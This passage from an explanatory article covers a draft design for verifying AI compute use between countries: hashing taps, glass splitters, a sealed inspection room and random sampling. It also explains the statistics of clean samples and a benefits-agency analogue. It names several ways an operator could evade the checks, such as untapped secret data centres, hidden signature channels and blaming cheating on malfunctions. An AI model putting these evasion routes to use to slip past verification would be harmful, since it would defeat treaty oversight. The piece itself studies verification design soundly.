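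This trick doesn't work with a plain hash, because a given file has only one correct hash. Anyone who has the file can recompute the hash and confirm that it contains nothing extra.

### Cankaya's sealed room

In the 2026 working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, applies this idea to AI. The draft imagines that the United States and China agree to run only approved AI models and to ban certain uses of them. Each would want to check the other's data centres without revealing its own models or its users' data. Cankaya proposes the following steps.

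1. The verifying country installs a simple device called a tap on the cables that carry data in and out of a group of AI servers. The tap hashes everything that passes but can't interpret it.
2. The tap sends out only hashes. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything it sends, and the operator recomputes the hashes to check that nothing else is leaving.
3. The operator passes the hashes on through its own equipment, to remove any secrets hidden in the timing or the light. A second splitter shows the verifier's device what the operator actually sent.
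4. The operator keeps the contents, along with a list of what each group of hashes represents.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator supplies the matching contents to a sealed room inside its own data centre.
6. Computers belonging to the operator, the verifier and a third party check the contents against the hashes, rerun the AI model and look for banned uses. A verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree.

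Neither country has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya writes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In this design, the parts both sides must trust are mostly glass, such as the splitters, which either side can examine under a microscope.

The computer that reruns the model doesn't have to be trustworthy either. A simpler machine gives it the input but withholds the answer the operator recorded, so the computer can't copy it. The operator also logs details such as how many requests the server was processing together, because these can change the model's output.

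Cankaya also has the taps sign their hashes. These signatures could reintroduce Simmons's hidden channel unless the signature method allows only one valid signature for each message.

If the operator can't produce contents that match a hash, it fails the check outright, so it can't benefit from destroying an embarrassing record. The agency could benefit from doing that if it faced no consequences for failing to open a commitment.

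A benefits agency could use a much cheaper version. The claimant's phone would hash her form with a salt and send the hash to the union before the agency replied. The union would later choose claims at random, and the agency would open them in front of an auditor. Like the tap, the phone captures the data at a point the operator doesn't control, so the sample could include claims the agency never logged.

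### What 300 clean samples prove

The verifier doesn't have to check much. Suppose a share p of all the work breaks the rules. The chance that one random sample is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n samples are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that would still produce n clean samples 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. With 300 clean samples, the limit is about 1%. If 1% or more of the work broke the rules, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence means. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the operator is honest.

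| Clean samples | Largest share of violations at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The total amount of work doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 samples give the same percentage for a small agency and a huge data centre. But the same percentage covers more work when the total is larger. 1% of 10,000 claims is 100. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that handles 17 billion requests a day, and even 0.03% of those is about 5 million.

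The rule also depends on several assumptions:

- The operator can't predict or influence which samples the verifier chooses.
- The hashes cover all the work. A secret data centre without taps would never enter the sample, and Cankaya's draft doesn't try to solve that problem.
- The operator is committed to the contents before it learns which ones the verifier will check.
- Every check finds a violation if there is one. If the checks catch only half of them, 300 clean samples limit violations to about 2%, not 1%.

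Like any random audit, a sample of 300 would probably miss a single altered claim.

Because only a small number of requests need checking, zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, 100 chips could check about 11,000 requests a day, enough to limit violations to 0.028%. A model 100 times larger would need roughly ten times as many chips. Such a proof could show that an approved model produced an answer, but someone would still have to judge whether the use was allowed.

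### False alarms and who is to blame

The 3/n rule applies only when every sample is clean, which may never happen. Some checks are clear-cut, such as whether a model is on the approved list. Deciding whether a conversation amounts to a banned influence campaign takes judgement. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could do this, but they will make mistakes.

Suppose the checks wrongly flag one innocent sample in 1,000. With 10,000 samples a day, an honest operator would get about ten false alarms daily. An operator that used 0.03% of the system for banned work would add about three real ones, but the daily total would often vary that much by chance. Over a month, the 90 extra alarms would stand out, but only if the verifier knew the normal rate precisely. If the operator had been cheating since the first day, the verifier's estimate of that rate would already include the violations.

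When a hash doesn't match, the cause could be cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The design relies on countries being afraid of getting caught, so it works less well if a country that cheats can plausibly blame a malfunction. But if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation, the treaty will soon collapse. Cankaya says the two sides would need to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate them, but doesn't set out a procedure.

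Faults could also leak secrets. The verifier could program its computer to disagree with the others whenever it detected, say, a particular training method. The verifier would then learn from the disagreement that the method had been used, even though no verdict left the room. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

Nobody has tested the complete design. Cankaya presents it as a draft for experts to criticise and leaves basic engineering questions open, such as how to supply the sealed room with power securely. Some parts are already in use elsewhere. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic.

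A benefits tribunal could act on a mismatch more easily than a treaty body could. In a treaty dispute, one country needs to know whether the mismatch was deliberate before it accuses the other of cheating. If the union's hash matches an income of 1,240 and the agency's log shows 1,420, the tribunal can correct the claimant's income without knowing why the log is wrong.
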